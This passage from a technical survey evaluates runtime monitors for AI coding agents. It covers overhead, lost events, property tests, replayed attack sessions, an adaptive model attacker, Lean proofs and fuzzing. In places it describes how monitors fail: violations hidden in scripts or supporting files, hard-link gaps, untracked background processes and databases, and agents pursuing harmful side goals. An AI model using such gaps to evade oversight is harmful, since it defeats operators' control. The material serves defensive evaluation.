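Jiang and colleagues' tests show that dropping events keeps the machine fast but gives an intruder a chance to hide, while storing every event can slow down programs that have done nothing unusual. The researchers modified Sysdig to pause a program whenever Sysdig's buffer was full, and ran two web applications with separate limits on processor time. When one application produced too many events, the other lost up to 84% of its performance.

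When the recorder fails, stopping seems the better default for an agent that has valuable credentials or can change production systems. A web server has to keep answering requests, but a coding agent can usually wait, and nobody can properly record an action after it has happened. Hi-Fi and LPM already block operations they can't record. An operator could also pause the agent's processes and resume them once the recorder works again, though some network connections may time out.

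Letting the agent continue while events are being lost may be reasonable if it is working on a disposable copy of a project, has no access to secrets, and is under a monitor like ContractWarden, which keeps blocking forbidden actions when its event buffer is full. The recorder should then log when the gap began and ended and, if possible, how many events were lost.

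## Measuring the slowdown

People are likely to switch off a monitor that noticeably slows their work, however complete its records are. *Overhead* is the extra running time or processor time a monitor adds, as a percentage of what the same work takes without it. Published figures for agent monitors range from 0.2% to 179%, and ActPlane has results near both ends of that range. Most of the spread comes from what the researchers tested and which machine they used.

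### Where the time goes

Cui and colleagues list the work that Agent-Warden does for each event:

1. The kernel runs the eBPF program attached to the hook.
2. The program identifies the process and the file, and checks that the operation succeeded.
3. It looks up their labels and updates them.
4. It writes a record of the new edge to the ring buffer.
5. An ordinary program takes the record out of the buffer and adds the edge to the graph.

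A monitor that enforces rules also has to check them, usually before the operation goes ahead. The monitor or the kernel also has to clear a process's label when the process ends and a file's label when the file disappears.

The process that triggered the event waits for the first four steps. The fifth runs separately, often on another processor core, so a test on a machine with idle cores may show almost no delay from it. It still uses processor time, which matters on a busy machine. Cui and colleagues therefore report both running time and processor time, but they didn't time the steps individually, so their results don't show which step takes the most time.

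*ContractWarden* has a partial breakdown. Its designers ran a loop that opens, reads and closes a file one million times, once with an ordinary file and once with a protected one. A third test used 14 files and 700,000 cycles. They timed each test in four configurations, with these median results in milliseconds:

| Configuration | Ordinary file | Protected file | 14 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 765 | 788 | 963 |
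| Monitor loaded, but not tracking the test process | 872 | 890 | 1,035 |
| Tracking the process, with rules that allow everything | 1,020 | 1,058 | 1,157 |
| Tracking the process, with the real rules | 1,020 | 1,070 | 1,166 |

With the ordinary file, ContractWarden added 255 milliseconds, or about 0.26 microseconds per cycle. Loading the monitor accounted for 107 milliseconds and tracking the process for the other 148. Switching to the real rules made no measurable difference. In the other two tests, the real rules accounted for 4–5% of the added time. ContractWarden's designers warn against concluding that looking up a rule takes no time, and the time measured with the "allow everything" configuration may already include some of the lookup time.

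Monitoring an agent can also slow other programs on the same machine. The test process in the second row of the table had nothing to do with any monitored task, yet it ran 8–14% slower because the hooks run for every process. A database on that machine would also be delayed each time it opened a file, though the delay would be a much smaller share of its running time.

Rules are a bigger expense in ActPlane. Zheng and colleagues timed single operations with different numbers of rules loaded, none of which applied to the operation. The medians are in microseconds:

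| Operation | No monitor | 1 rule | 32 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | 0.58 | 1.24 | 6.92 | 13.40 |
| Write to a file | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Connect to a network address | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.98 | 3.17 |
| Create a process (`fork`) | 48.94 | 52.06 | 74.05 | 69.33 |
| Load a program (`exec`) | 248.30 | 263.95 | 314.86 | 317.03 |

With 32 rules, ActPlane adds 6.34 microseconds to opening a file, and about 90% of that comes from the 31 rules after the first. ActPlane compares the file's path with its list of rules, so a longer list takes longer. ContractWarden instead looks up the file's inode in a table and checks a few bits, so protecting more files should add little delay. More rules shouldn't make `fork` faster, so the drop from 74 to 69 microseconds in the `fork` row is probably measurement noise.

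### The published figures and their workloads

| Monitor | Workload | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Warden, x86-64 | 1,000 cycles of starting programs and reading, writing and renaming files | 0.2% or 1.1%, depending on how it stores labels |
| Agent-Warden, ARM64 | The same | 3.5% |
| ActPlane, 32 rules | Replay of 68 tool actions from an agent | 1.9% |
| ActPlane, 32 rules | Building the Linux kernel | 6.5% |
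| ActPlane, 100 rules | Building the Linux kernel | Up to 8.4% |
| ContractWarden, virtual machine | Repeatedly opening and reading files | 12–13% |
| ContractWarden, physical machine | The same | 36–62% |
| ActPlane, virtual machine | The same, run by ContractWarden's designers | 33–61% |
| ActPlane, physical machine | The same, run by ContractWarden's designers | 137–179% |

The last column does not give a fair ranking of the monitors, because the length of a cycle differs between tests. Agent-Warden's test starts new programs in every cycle, which is slow even without a monitor. A cycle takes about 1.6 milliseconds on the x86-64 machine, roughly 2,000 times as long as one of ContractWarden's file cycles. A monitor that added one microsecond to each cycle would show an overhead of 0.06% in Agent-Warden's test and 131% in ContractWarden's.

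ContractWarden and ActPlane ran the same file tests on the same machines, and ContractWarden was faster in all of them. This is fair evidence about file operations, but ContractWarden's designers chose the tests and used a fixed older version of ActPlane. They acknowledge that file tests on two platforms don't represent all agent workloads. ActPlane also supports rules that ContractWarden can't express.

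### How one monitor can show both 2% and 179%

Suppose a piece of work includes $n$ monitored operations, and the monitor adds a time $\delta$ to each. Without the monitor, the agent's tools run for a time $T$, and the agent spends a further time $W$ waiting for its model. Then

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{n\,\delta}{T + W}$$

The 179% comes from the 14-file test on the physical machine. The test took 0.994 seconds without a monitor and 2.775 seconds with ActPlane, so ActPlane added 1.781 seconds. If this version of the test also ran 700,000 cycles, $\delta$ was about 2.5 microseconds. The test only uses files and never calls a model, so $W$ is zero and the overhead is 1.781 / 0.994, or 179%.

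If an agent's tool call runs 10,000 of the same cycles, they take about 14 milliseconds without a monitor. ActPlane adds 25 milliseconds, doing the same work for each file as in the 179% test. Zheng and colleagues put a single model turn at 2 to 10 seconds, so the overhead is 1.3% if the agent waits 2 seconds for its model and about 0.3% if it waits 10.

ActPlane's own figures give a similar result. With 32 rules, opening 10,000 files takes an extra 63 milliseconds, or 0.6–3.2% of the model's turn, a delay that someone watching a single agent would hardly notice.

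The speed of the machine also changes the percentage. In the test with an ordinary file, ContractWarden had these results:

| | Without the monitor | Added by ContractWarden | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | 14.86 seconds | 1.75 seconds | 12% |
| Physical machine | 0.81 seconds | 0.47 seconds | 58% |

The physical machine has the higher percentage slowdown but the shorter delay. *ContractWarden* attributes this to the same fixed amount of work being a larger share of a faster run. That explains only part of the difference, because the added time was also almost four times as long in the virtual machine. The percentage was still lower there because the native time was 18 times as long.

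### How far to trust the small figures

ActPlane's 1.9% slowdown is the figure closest to ordinary agent use, but it is hard to interpret because it isn't clear whether the test included the time an agent spends waiting for the model. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low figure to these waits, which they say are much longer than the time taken by system calls. But they also write that they used fixed workloads to remove variation in the model's response time.

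If the replay included a pause of at least 2 seconds with each of the 68 actions, then 1.9% would mean that ActPlane added at least 38 milliseconds per action. Zheng and colleagues also claim that the overhead for a whole tool call is five to six orders of magnitude smaller than a model turn, which would be at most 100 microseconds. The two figures can't both be typical of the same work. The replay may have had short pauses or none, in which case the overhead in a live session would be lower than 1.9%. The 100-microsecond limit holds only for tool calls that do very little, since loading one program takes an extra 67 microseconds with 32 rules.

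Small overheads are also hard to distinguish from random variation. Agent-Warden's 0.2% overhead is an average over 90 rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. Assuming the rounds were independent, the average is uncertain by about 0.25 points either way, so the true overhead could be zero. ActPlane's end-to-end tests had three runs per configuration. If those runs varied as much as Agent-Warden's, its 1.9% overhead would be uncertain by about 3 points.

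A percentage slowdown that counts time spent waiting for the model as part of the run time is also useful only for some purposes. It describes the delay for a person using one agent. But if a company runs 50 agents on one server, other agents use the processor while one waits for its model. The monitor's extra processor time then limits how many agents the server can run, however long the pauses are. Faster models would also raise the percentage by shortening the pauses, even if the monitor didn't change.

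### Monitors that hold or stage actions

Tether and Kairos do more work for each action because they keep its effects away from the real files and network until they reach a decision. Hempel and colleagues report that Kairos adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request. They call this negligible next to the time the model takes. That is true for an agent that edits a few files, but less so for one that builds a large program:

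| Monitor | Added time | Effect of 10,000 operations |
|---|---|---|
| ContractWarden | 0.26 microseconds per file cycle | 2.6 milliseconds |
| ActPlane, 32 rules | 6.3 microseconds per file opened | 63 milliseconds |
| Kairos | 1.9 milliseconds per file operation | 19 seconds |

These figures come from different machines, and the last column assumes that the operations happen one after another, but the gap is still large enough to matter. Kairos is slower because a file operation must leave the virtual machine and go through an ordinary program on the host, whereas the other two do their checks inside the kernel. Kairos limits the slowdown by mediating only the working directory. An agent's installed tools and temporary files stay inside the virtual machine, so using them adds no extra delay.

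The delay is much longer when the agent has to wait for the decision oracle, as when it requests a web page from an unfamiliar site. If the oracle is a language model, the wait could last seconds.

Sistla and colleagues give no timings for Tether, but they say that `strace` slowed their experiments and that a faster tracer, such as one using eBPF, could replace it. `strace` normally stops the traced process at the start and end of each system call and switches to a separate program, which is far slower than running a few instructions in the kernel. Tether also sets up a new file-system layer for every command. Its prototype runs the policy directly in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, and Sistla and colleagues suggest a compiled version for heavier use.

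A slow monitor can become a security problem if it has a time limit. In Tether's tests, Sistla and colleagues counted a session as unblocked if the tracing timed out. Only one attack session timed out, and Tether had already blocked the attack. An operator would still have to decide whether to allow a command that exceeds the monitor's time limit, and refusing it is safer.

### How fast the log grows

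The labels take up little space. ActPlane's 64-bit labels would need about 8 megabytes for a million files, plus the bookkeeping to find them. A log, by contrast, grows with every event, even when the agent keeps using the same files.

None of the papers on these five monitors gives a figure for log growth in ordinary use, so an operator has to estimate it. If a recorder stored 100 bytes for each system call, the two rates from Mao and colleagues' scheduling tests (15,000 calls per second for compiling and 1.1 million for a file scan) would give:

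| Workload | Data per second | Data per hour | Time to fill a 256-kilobyte buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling | 1.5 megabytes | 5.4 gigabytes | 175 milliseconds |
| File scan | 110 megabytes | 396 gigabytes | 2.4 milliseconds |

The last column shows the longest the collecting program could pause before the recorder had to drop events. ContractWarden uses a buffer of this size and dropped no events in its file tests. But its buffer holds audit events, not a full provenance record, so the result doesn't show that this much memory would be enough for a complete recorder.

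These estimates are probably too high for an agent monitor, because most agent monitors store much less than older whole-system recorders such as CamFlow. Agent-Warden records events that spread a label or rename a file, so unrelated programs add little to its graph. Tether combines reads of standard system directories into one entry, since a single directory listing could otherwise produce hundreds of entries. When an event matches a rule, ActPlane's kernel code sends out only the rule's identifier. This keeps the log very small, but an investigator couldn't use it to reconstruct what the agent did on a day when it broke no rules.

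### Measuring it on one's own machine

Since the published figures depend so heavily on the workload, an operator should test the monitor on the work the agent will actually do. The following procedure draws mainly on ContractWarden's method:

1. **Record a few real sessions and replay their tool calls without the model.** This gives the same work every time. Note how long the agent originally waited for the model, so that the results can include or exclude the waiting.
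2. **Prepare several configurations.** Run the work without the monitor, with the monitor loaded but idle, with rules that allow everything, and with the real rules. Add a version in which some rules fire.
3. **Run every configuration in each round, in random order.** Do a few warm-up rounds first, because a program often runs faster once its files are in memory. ContractWarden's designers used five warm-up rounds and 30 measured ones. They also checked that every run processed identical file contents.
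4. **Compare runs within the same round.** If round $r$ takes a time $M_r$ with the monitor and $B_r$ without it, the overhead for that round, as a percentage, is

$$100\left(\frac{M_r}{B_r} - 1\right)$$

5. **Report the median over all rounds and its uncertainty.** Give the added seconds, processor time and log size as well as the percentage.

The pairing in step 4 matters because a machine's speed drifts. Suppose three rounds take 10.0, 10.4 and 11.0 seconds without the monitor, and 10.3, 10.7 and 11.3 seconds with it. The monitor adds 0.3 seconds in each round, an overhead of about 3%. Without pairing, this slowdown could be missed because the two sets of times overlap.

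All of ActPlane's overhead figures come from runs in which no rule fired, so the delay when a rule does fire has to be measured separately. In a separate test by Zheng and colleagues, it took a median of 176 microseconds to start a forbidden program and receive the report of the violation. The agent then has to read the refusal and try something else, which takes at least one more model turn. One mistaken refusal could therefore add 2 to 10 seconds, as much as the extra time from opening 300,000 to 1.6 million files with 32 rules loaded. Correcting an over-broad rule may speed up an agent more than making the hooks faster.

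The results should also include the time people spend. ContractWarden's timings exclude starting the monitor, proposing a contract and getting a person to confirm it. If confirmation takes one minute, it adds as much delay as about 230 million of the file cycles in its overhead breakdown.

Every running time should appear with the number of lost events, because a recorder that drops half its events has less to store and may look faster, as Sysdig did under Linux's default scheduler in the comparison with Venus. The test needs to generate a known number of events so that the operator can check how many reached the log. If any are missing, the operator should fix the loss and measure the time again.

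## Testing whether the monitor works

A monitor can be fast, lose no events and still miss the upload that an operator installed it to stop. The designers of agent monitors have looked for such failures in four ways:

| Test | Procedure | What a good result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property test | A small program tries one operation that the monitor should refuse or allow | The monitor handles that operation correctly | Operations that nobody thought to try |
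| Agent trace test | An agent reaches a point where it may break a rule, and the test follows what it does next | The rules, the monitor and the agent together lead to compliance | How often real sessions reach such a point |
| Attack and benign runs | The monitor processes whole sessions, some with an attack and some without | How many attacks get through and how much harmless work stops | Attacks unlike those in the set |
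| Proof | A proof checker confirms that a property follows from the rules | The property holds for every possible sequence of actions | Whether the running system behaves like the mathematical model |

### Nineteen properties, thirty times each

*ContractWarden* derives 19 properties from its threat model and tests each one 30 times, in random order, clearing leftover processes and rules between tests. All 570 runs passed. It judges each run by what the system call returned and what happened to the file or connection. This is better evidence than the monitor's own log, because a monitor could log a refusal and still leave a forbidden file on the disk.

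The set includes the tests of open connections, sibling processes and failed setups described earlier. Others check that:

- a file that one task may not open stays available to a different task
- ContractWarden can tell all 64 label positions apart, refusing access for 32 of them and allowing it for the other 32
- a protected file stays protected after somebody renames it or links to it
- a new process or file that gets a recycled number doesn't inherit the old one's restrictions
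- the network restriction passes through named pipes and local sockets

Several of these tests include an operation that must succeed. Without such controls, a monitor that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

One test passes if protection stops at its known limit of 32 folders down, so passing it doesn't mean that anything deeper is protected. An operator therefore has to read the list of properties as well as the score.

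The 570 runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because looking up a label in a table gives the same answer every time. Repetition mainly helps to find faults that depend on timing. If such a fault let a forbidden operation through in 5% of attempts, all 30 runs would still pass with probability $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%.

### The same tests on ActPlane

The ContractWarden paper also reports running each of the 19 tests once on a fixed older version of ActPlane. A preliminary check confirmed that ActPlane had loaded and could refuse an operation on the test machine, since a failure might otherwise have meant only that it wasn't running. ActPlane passed 9 tests, partly passed 4 and failed 3. It didn't support the operation in 2 others, and in the remaining test it behaved differently in a way the paper doesn't count as a failure.

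They advise against reading these results as a ranking. The properties come from ContractWarden's own threat model, and several results reflect different design choices, such as what happens to a process when a rule changes. One run per test is also too few to estimate how often ActPlane passes. A set of tests written for ActPlane would probably include the rule "run the tests before committing", which ContractWarden can't express.

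The individual failures are still useful to anyone who runs ActPlane. Besides the unchecked sends and leftover empty files described earlier, they show that this version doesn't follow data through local sockets.

### Compliant and violating sessions

The 190 sessions on which Zheng and colleagues tried their 38 translated policies also tested how an agent responds to ActPlane. The policies came from 15 projects, and 20 of them concern a single event while 18 depend on history. For each policy, a Codex agent with GPT-5.5 wrote five short sessions in the project's real repository. It could read the policy but knew nothing about ActPlane's rule language or the monitors in the test. The five sessions were:

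- a permitted action close to the limit of the policy
- a permitted action that looks like a violation
- a violation in an ordinary tool call
- a violation by a script that the agent wrote in an earlier step
- a violation hidden in a supporting file, started by a command that looks harmless

This gives 76 compliant sessions and 114 violations. Zheng and colleagues replayed each session and let the tested agent continue for up to five more tool steps. A violation counted as corrected only if the monitor intervened and the agent then complied.

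The evaluation compared ActPlane with three checks at the tool-call boundary. A prompt filter asks a language model about each call, pattern matching compares the call's text with a list, and FIDES tracks information-flow labels between tool calls. The evaluation also tested a version of ActPlane that gave the agent a generic refusal instead of an explanation.

| Monitor | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant sessions handled correctly (of 76) | Correct overall |
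|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

ActPlane made mistakes on 18 of the 76 compliant sessions (24%). The three tool-layer checks did worse, with 24 to 28 mistakes, but few people would put up with even ActPlane's rate in daily use. Ordinary work should cause fewer mistakes, because all 76 sessions were designed to come close to a violation.

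ActPlane's advantage comes from catching effects that programs further down the process tree produce. All the monitors did about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-layer checks caught almost none of the hidden ones because the forbidden operation never appeared in a tool call.

The size of the gap depends on the mix of sessions. Two-thirds of the violations were indirect by design. A check that caught every direct violation and nothing else would catch 38 of 114, or 33%, close to the 34–40% that the tool-layer checks detected. An operator whose agents break rules mostly in plain tool calls would see a much smaller gap.

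The same language model, Qwen3.6-27B, was the agent under test and judged the outcomes, so it might overlook the same mistakes in both roles. People reviewed the cases the judge flagged as doubtful and 50 others chosen at random, and agreed with the judge every time. Agreement on 50 random cases is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek-Pro V4 in both roles. ActPlane scored 77.4% and the ranking stayed the same, so the result probably doesn't depend on one model's judgment.

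### What an explanation changes

ActPlane detected 88 violations when it explained its refusals and 86 when it didn't. The agent complied after 86 of the 88 explained refusals and 27 of the 86 unexplained ones.

The measure understates how much protection the version without explanations gives. If ActPlane blocks an upload and the agent then gives up, the violation counts as uncorrected even though the data stayed on the machine. Someone who mainly wants to prevent leaks would care more about whether the block worked than about what the agent did next.

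Explanations also raised the number of compliant sessions that ActPlane wrongly handled from 1 to 18. Zheng and colleagues don't say why, but a likely reason is that many of the rules only send the agent a message. If such a rule is too broad, a message with no content does little harm, but a clear and mistaken explanation can lead the agent to change work that was already correct.

### Tasks that require something unsafe

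Another test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something unsafe, such as leaking credentials or wiping a system's configuration. Before each task, a separate agent read the description and wrote rules. It found something to forbid in 303 of the 361 tasks.

Without a monitor, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of the 361 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of those, or 74%. Some of the 28 failures were harmful messages or harmful text in files, which ActPlane isn't designed to prevent. In others, the effect occurred inside another service, where ActPlane has no hooks.

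ActPlane also triggered on 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. If that means 16% of the 255 safe tasks, ActPlane made about 41 unnecessary interventions, compared with 78 useful ones.

The test suits ActPlane because the rule-writing agent could often find the dangerous file or command in the task description. With prompt injection, the danger comes from a page the agent reads later, and the description gives no hint of it. The 74% is therefore better evidence of how ActPlane handles harmful requests from users than of how it handles prompt injection.

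ActPlane must also let the agent finish its work. On 21 coding tasks, scores for doing what the user asked were 9.9 points higher with ActPlane than without a monitor, and scores for implementation and testing were 9.7 points higher. Compliance scores rose by only 2.8 points. Zheng and colleagues chose these tasks from a set of 217 because they contained rules that ActPlane could enforce, so the gains may not extend to the other tasks.

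### Replaying attacks and ordinary work

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded sessions from two public collections, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, by rebuilding each task's environment and replaying the commands step by step. In the benign runs, an agent had only an ordinary task, while in the attack runs it also pursued a harmful side goal.

The evaluation compared Tether with Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a second language model approves or refuses each command. Auto Mode ran first with its default rules, then with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

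| Source and monitor | Attacks blocked | Benign runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **MonitoringBenchHonest** | | |
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| **LinuxArena** | | |
| Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
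| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether blocked all 344 attacks. Auto Mode blocked 315 with its default rules and 307 with Tether's policy. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, and its verdict on the same run could vary. But on the LinuxArena runs, Auto Mode with Tether's policy stopped a third as many harmless sessions as Tether did.

The perfect score covers a narrow range of harmful goals. The 199 attacks come from MonitoringBenchHonest, which contains only four such goals, compared with 81 in LinuxArena. The runs are useful evidence that Tether can stop many routes to the same few goals, but they are weaker evidence that it can stop attacks with other goals.

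The recorded sessions that Sistla and colleagues used to refine Tether's policy also came from these collections. The researchers set each task's labels and approved paths without using the harmful goal, which avoids the most obvious form of cheating, but a policy tuned to one set of runs will usually do somewhat worse on new ones. Replay also can't show how an agent would react to a refusal. A live agent might finish the task in a permitted way, or look for a route that Tether doesn't cover.

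### The runs that Tether's score leaves out

The 344 attacks are only those in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues excluded runs for several reasons:

- They couldn't imitate an outside service that the run needed.
- They couldn't replay the run to the end, for example because the attack began only after the agent had finished.
- The agent used background processes or databases, which Tether doesn't yet follow.
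- The harm was in the content, such as malicious code in a file that the agent was allowed to edit.

They then examined out-of-scope runs that they could still replay. They classified 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs as attacks or behaviour that could only be assessed by inspecting the content. A stricter policy, which blocks all background processes and database connections, intercepted another 36.3% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5% of LinuxArena runs.

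Readers can't calculate from these figures what share of all attacks Tether blocks, because Sistla and colleagues give percentages without counts, don't make clear what total the percentages refer to, and don't separate attacks from benign runs. Some of the extra interceptions may therefore have stopped legitimate work.

The overall detection rate could vary widely depending on the missing number of out-of-scope attacks. If there were 100 and the stricter policy caught 70, the overall rate would be 414 of 444, or 93%. If there were 1,000 and it caught 700, the rate would be 1,044 of 1,344, or 78%.

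The exclusions also affect the comparison with Auto Mode, because they remove the runs where a language model might help by reading the code and noticing that a permitted edit is malicious. The two methods have different weaknesses, so an operator could use both.

### An attacker that keeps trying

Recorded attacks don't adapt to the monitor, so Sistla and colleagues also told a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to get past Tether. They gave it ten tasks in a small mock environment. Five required it to send a sensitive file to an outside server, and five to change a protected file. It had up to 15 rounds per task, and each round ended after 30 executed steps or 20 refusals.

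The attacker succeeded in 40% of cases against an early version of Tether and in none against the third version. One gap the attacker exposed involved hard links, which give a file a second name. Sistla and colleagues could find the cause of each successful attack and fix it, which is harder when the monitor is a language model.

The test discarded any command outside Tether's scope, so the final 0% doesn't cover background processes or databases. It also applies only to a version its designers had repaired after watching this attacker. A different model, or a person, might find other gaps.

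### What the proofs cover

A proof can cover action sequences of any length, while tests can only sample what an agent might do. Tether's designers and two other groups have used the proof language Lean to check properties of a monitor's rules. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor that checks tool calls against permissions that an agent can use up. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a theorem about monitors for agents that test other organisations' security.

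| Work | What the proofs cover | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | How rules combine, how labels change, and seven properties of the test policy | Tether translates system calls into the right actions, and the kernel, tracer and network proxy work |
| Agenra | Permissions, use limits, the origin of arguments, and changes to the rules | The Python code passes on calls faithfully, tools have only the effects they declare, and every call reaches the monitor |
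| Alignment Contracts | Every action that the monitor releases obeys the contract | Every real effect appears as a correct event, and none happens before the monitor has decided |

### Tether's four general properties and seven specific ones

Sistla and colleagues proved four properties that hold for any policy written in Tether's language:

- Adding a rule that allows an action can't cancel another rule's denial.
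- If a policy requires a second policy, anything the second one denies stays denied.
- The order in which somebody writes the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the labels and the agent's privilege unchanged.

These four properties prevent surprises when an engineer combines rules, but they don't guarantee a good policy, because a policy that allows everything satisfies all of them.

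Sistla and colleagues therefore also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in the tests. For each one, they define a bad state and prove that no sequence of allowed actions can reach it. If $\Pi$ is the policy, $S_0$ the starting state and $\bar{a}$ a sequence of actions, the statement is

$$\forall \bar{a} : \neg\text{Bad}(\text{exec}_\Pi(S_0, \bar{a}))$$

One property is that nothing labelled Secret enters the agent's session. Part of its proof shows how a few rules can cover sessions of any length. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the confidentiality label of the session:

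1. At the start, $\mathcal{T} \sqsubseteq \text{Sensitive}$.
2. Only two of Tether's eleven actions change $\mathcal{T}$: reading something into the session and receiving a network response. Both replace $\mathcal{T}$ with $\mathcal{T} \sqcup \sigma(r)$, where $\sigma(r)$ is the label of the source.
3. The policy allows these actions only if $\sigma(r) \sqsubseteq \text{Sensitive}$.
4. The join of two labels that are both at or below Sensitive is also at or below Sensitive, so the property still holds after the action.

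By induction, it holds after any number of actions. The full proof also has to show that a secret keeps its label when the agent copies it from file to file.

Sistla and colleagues used a language model to write the proofs. Lean reduces the risk of relying on the model because it checks every step and rejects a faulty proof. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the operator wanted.

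### Fuzzing the step from system calls to actions

This reasoning is about Tether's eleven actions, but a real program makes system calls. If a command reads a secret file in a way Tether doesn't recognise, no "read" action appears in the sequence, so the agent gets the secret even though the theorem remains true.

Linux offers many ways to move the same data. A program can use `cp`, a chain of pipes, a symbolic link or a system call that copies data inside the kernel. Sistla and colleagues tested Tether's translation of these methods by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to look for errors. Each test follows these steps:

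1. Generate a random provenance graph, with labelled files at the start and a sequence of operations on them.
2. Translate the graph directly into the correct sequence of Tether actions. Run these through the monitor and record its decision and the final labels.
3. Choose a random real method for each edge of the graph and combine the methods into a shell script.
4. Run the script under Tether's tracer, which infers its own sequence of actions. Run those through the same monitor.
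5. Compare the two decisions and the two sets of labels.

Suppose the graph specifies copying the company inventory to a temporary file, copying that file to a report and uploading the report. The monitor should deny the upload because the report is now Sensitive. The script might make the first copy with three linked `cat` commands and the second with `splice`, which moves data through a pipe inside the kernel. If the tracer missed the `splice`, the report would keep its Public label and the monitor would allow the upload. The developers would see that this decision differed from the correct one and know to investigate `splice`.

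The policy's decision must depend on the labels. If the policy allowed every upload, both paths would give the same answer even when the tracer had lost the inventory's label, and only comparing the final labels would reveal the error.

Fuzzing and the attacking model helped Sistla and colleagues find and fix several faults. They don't report how many cases they ran, so we can't easily estimate how many faults remain. The generator is also limited to the methods included in it. And because the same monitor evaluates both sequences, a mistake in its update rules would affect both results equally and go unnoticed.

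### Changing the rules without breaking the work

Rules change after testing, and a change that only adds permission can still break something. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The operator lists two permissions, and the monitor uses the first one that fits:

| | Original rules | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| First permission | Delete B once | Delete A or B once |
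| Second permission | Delete A once | Delete A once |
| Agent deletes A, then B | Allowed | B refused, because A used the first permission |
| Agent deletes B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agent tries to delete A twice | Second attempt refused | Allowed |

The wider permission breaks a legitimate task and allows a forbidden one. A test that happened to delete B first would find neither problem.

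Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check two things separately. If $\text{Adm}(P)$ is the set of call sequences that permissions $P$ allow, a revision from $P$ to $P'$ preserves existing work when

$$\text{Adm}(P) \subseteq \text{Adm}(P')$$

A policy $P'$ is safe when $\text{Adm}(P')$ contains no forbidden sequence. Being safe does not guarantee that $P'$ preserves existing workflows, or the reverse. In the main example, an agent may email a report to Alice once. Raising that limit to two preserves every existing workflow but also permits a second email.

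To check preservation, Agenra compares the use counts under the old and new permissions. Whenever the old permissions allow a call, the new ones must allow it too, and the same must hold for the next call with the updated counts. If this holds from the starting counts, then by induction the new permissions allow every sequence of calls that the old ones allow. In the deletion example, the check fails after the agent deletes A, because the old permissions still allow it to delete B and the new ones don't.

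In a test of 51 revisions, Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the revisions themselves and don't claim the revisions are typical. But the proofs cover the functions that Agenra uses when it runs, which makes them stronger than proofs about a separate model of the program.

Because Agenra works at the tool-call boundary, it has to trust a tool's declaration of what a script such as `refresh_docs.py` does.

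### A theorem that holds even for a hostile model

David and colleagues consider an agent that a security firm has hired out to test a client's websites. The agent may probe any subdomain of `example.com` with two types of harmless web request, up to 10,000 in total, and may report only to the operator's dashboard. A contract turns these terms into conditions on each event: the target must be in scope, the kind of action must be permitted and not separately forbidden, the request limit must not have been reached, and any declared disclosure must go to an approved recipient.

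A sequence of events satisfies the contract $C$ if each event is admissible given the ones before it:

$$\text{Sat}(e_1 \dots e_n, C) \iff \forall i : \text{Adm}(e_i,\, e_1 \dots e_{i-1},\, C)$$

Suppose a page at `api.example.com` redirects the agent to a different company's site. The monitor allows the original request but refuses the redirected one, whether the agent made a mistake or followed a hidden instruction.

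The soundness theorem guarantees that if every effect goes through the monitor, the resulting sequence satisfies the contract, even if an attacker controls the model. In outline, this follows from the definitions, because a monitor that releases only admissible events can't produce an inadmissible sequence unless something bypasses it. Most of the practical difficulty is therefore in ensuring that every effect goes through the monitor, a condition David and colleagues call the *Effect Observability Assumption*.

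The assumption can fail even with a well-placed kernel monitor. The contract distinguishes between types of web request, but encryption hides the type from the kernel. A wrapper around the agent's web tool could read the type, but would miss requests from a script that opens its own connection. A proxy that decrypts traffic and controls the only route to the network could enforce the contract, but someone would have to test that no other route exists. Lean can't do that, and David and colleagues say that it doesn't validate claims about a deployment.

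### An acceptance checklist

An operator should decide what counts as a pass before running these checks:

1. Confirm that the monitor is running. Try a forbidden operation with the monitor and without it. The operation should fail only with it.
2. For each rule, try a direct violation, the same violation from inside a script, and a similar action that the rule should allow. Check the file or connection itself as well as the log.
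3. For each rule about data, try passing the data through an intermediate file, a renamed file, a pipe and a connection that was open beforehand.
4. Repeat tests that depend on timing, such as startup and rule changes, at least 300 times. If all 300 runs pass and are independent, the failure rate is probably below 1%.
5. Run a few hundred ordinary sessions and count how many the monitor stops. Read each refusal to find out whether the rule was too broad or the monitor misinterpreted the action.
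6. Set aside some attack runs before anyone writes the rules, and use them only for the final test.
7. Report the attacks blocked as a share of all attack runs. List the excluded runs and the reasons for leaving them out.
8. Let a live agent continue after a refusal, and record whether it complies, gives up or tries another route.
9. Fill the event buffer, stop the monitor's background program and load an invalid rule. Check that the agent stops or continues as the operator intended, and that the log shows any gap.
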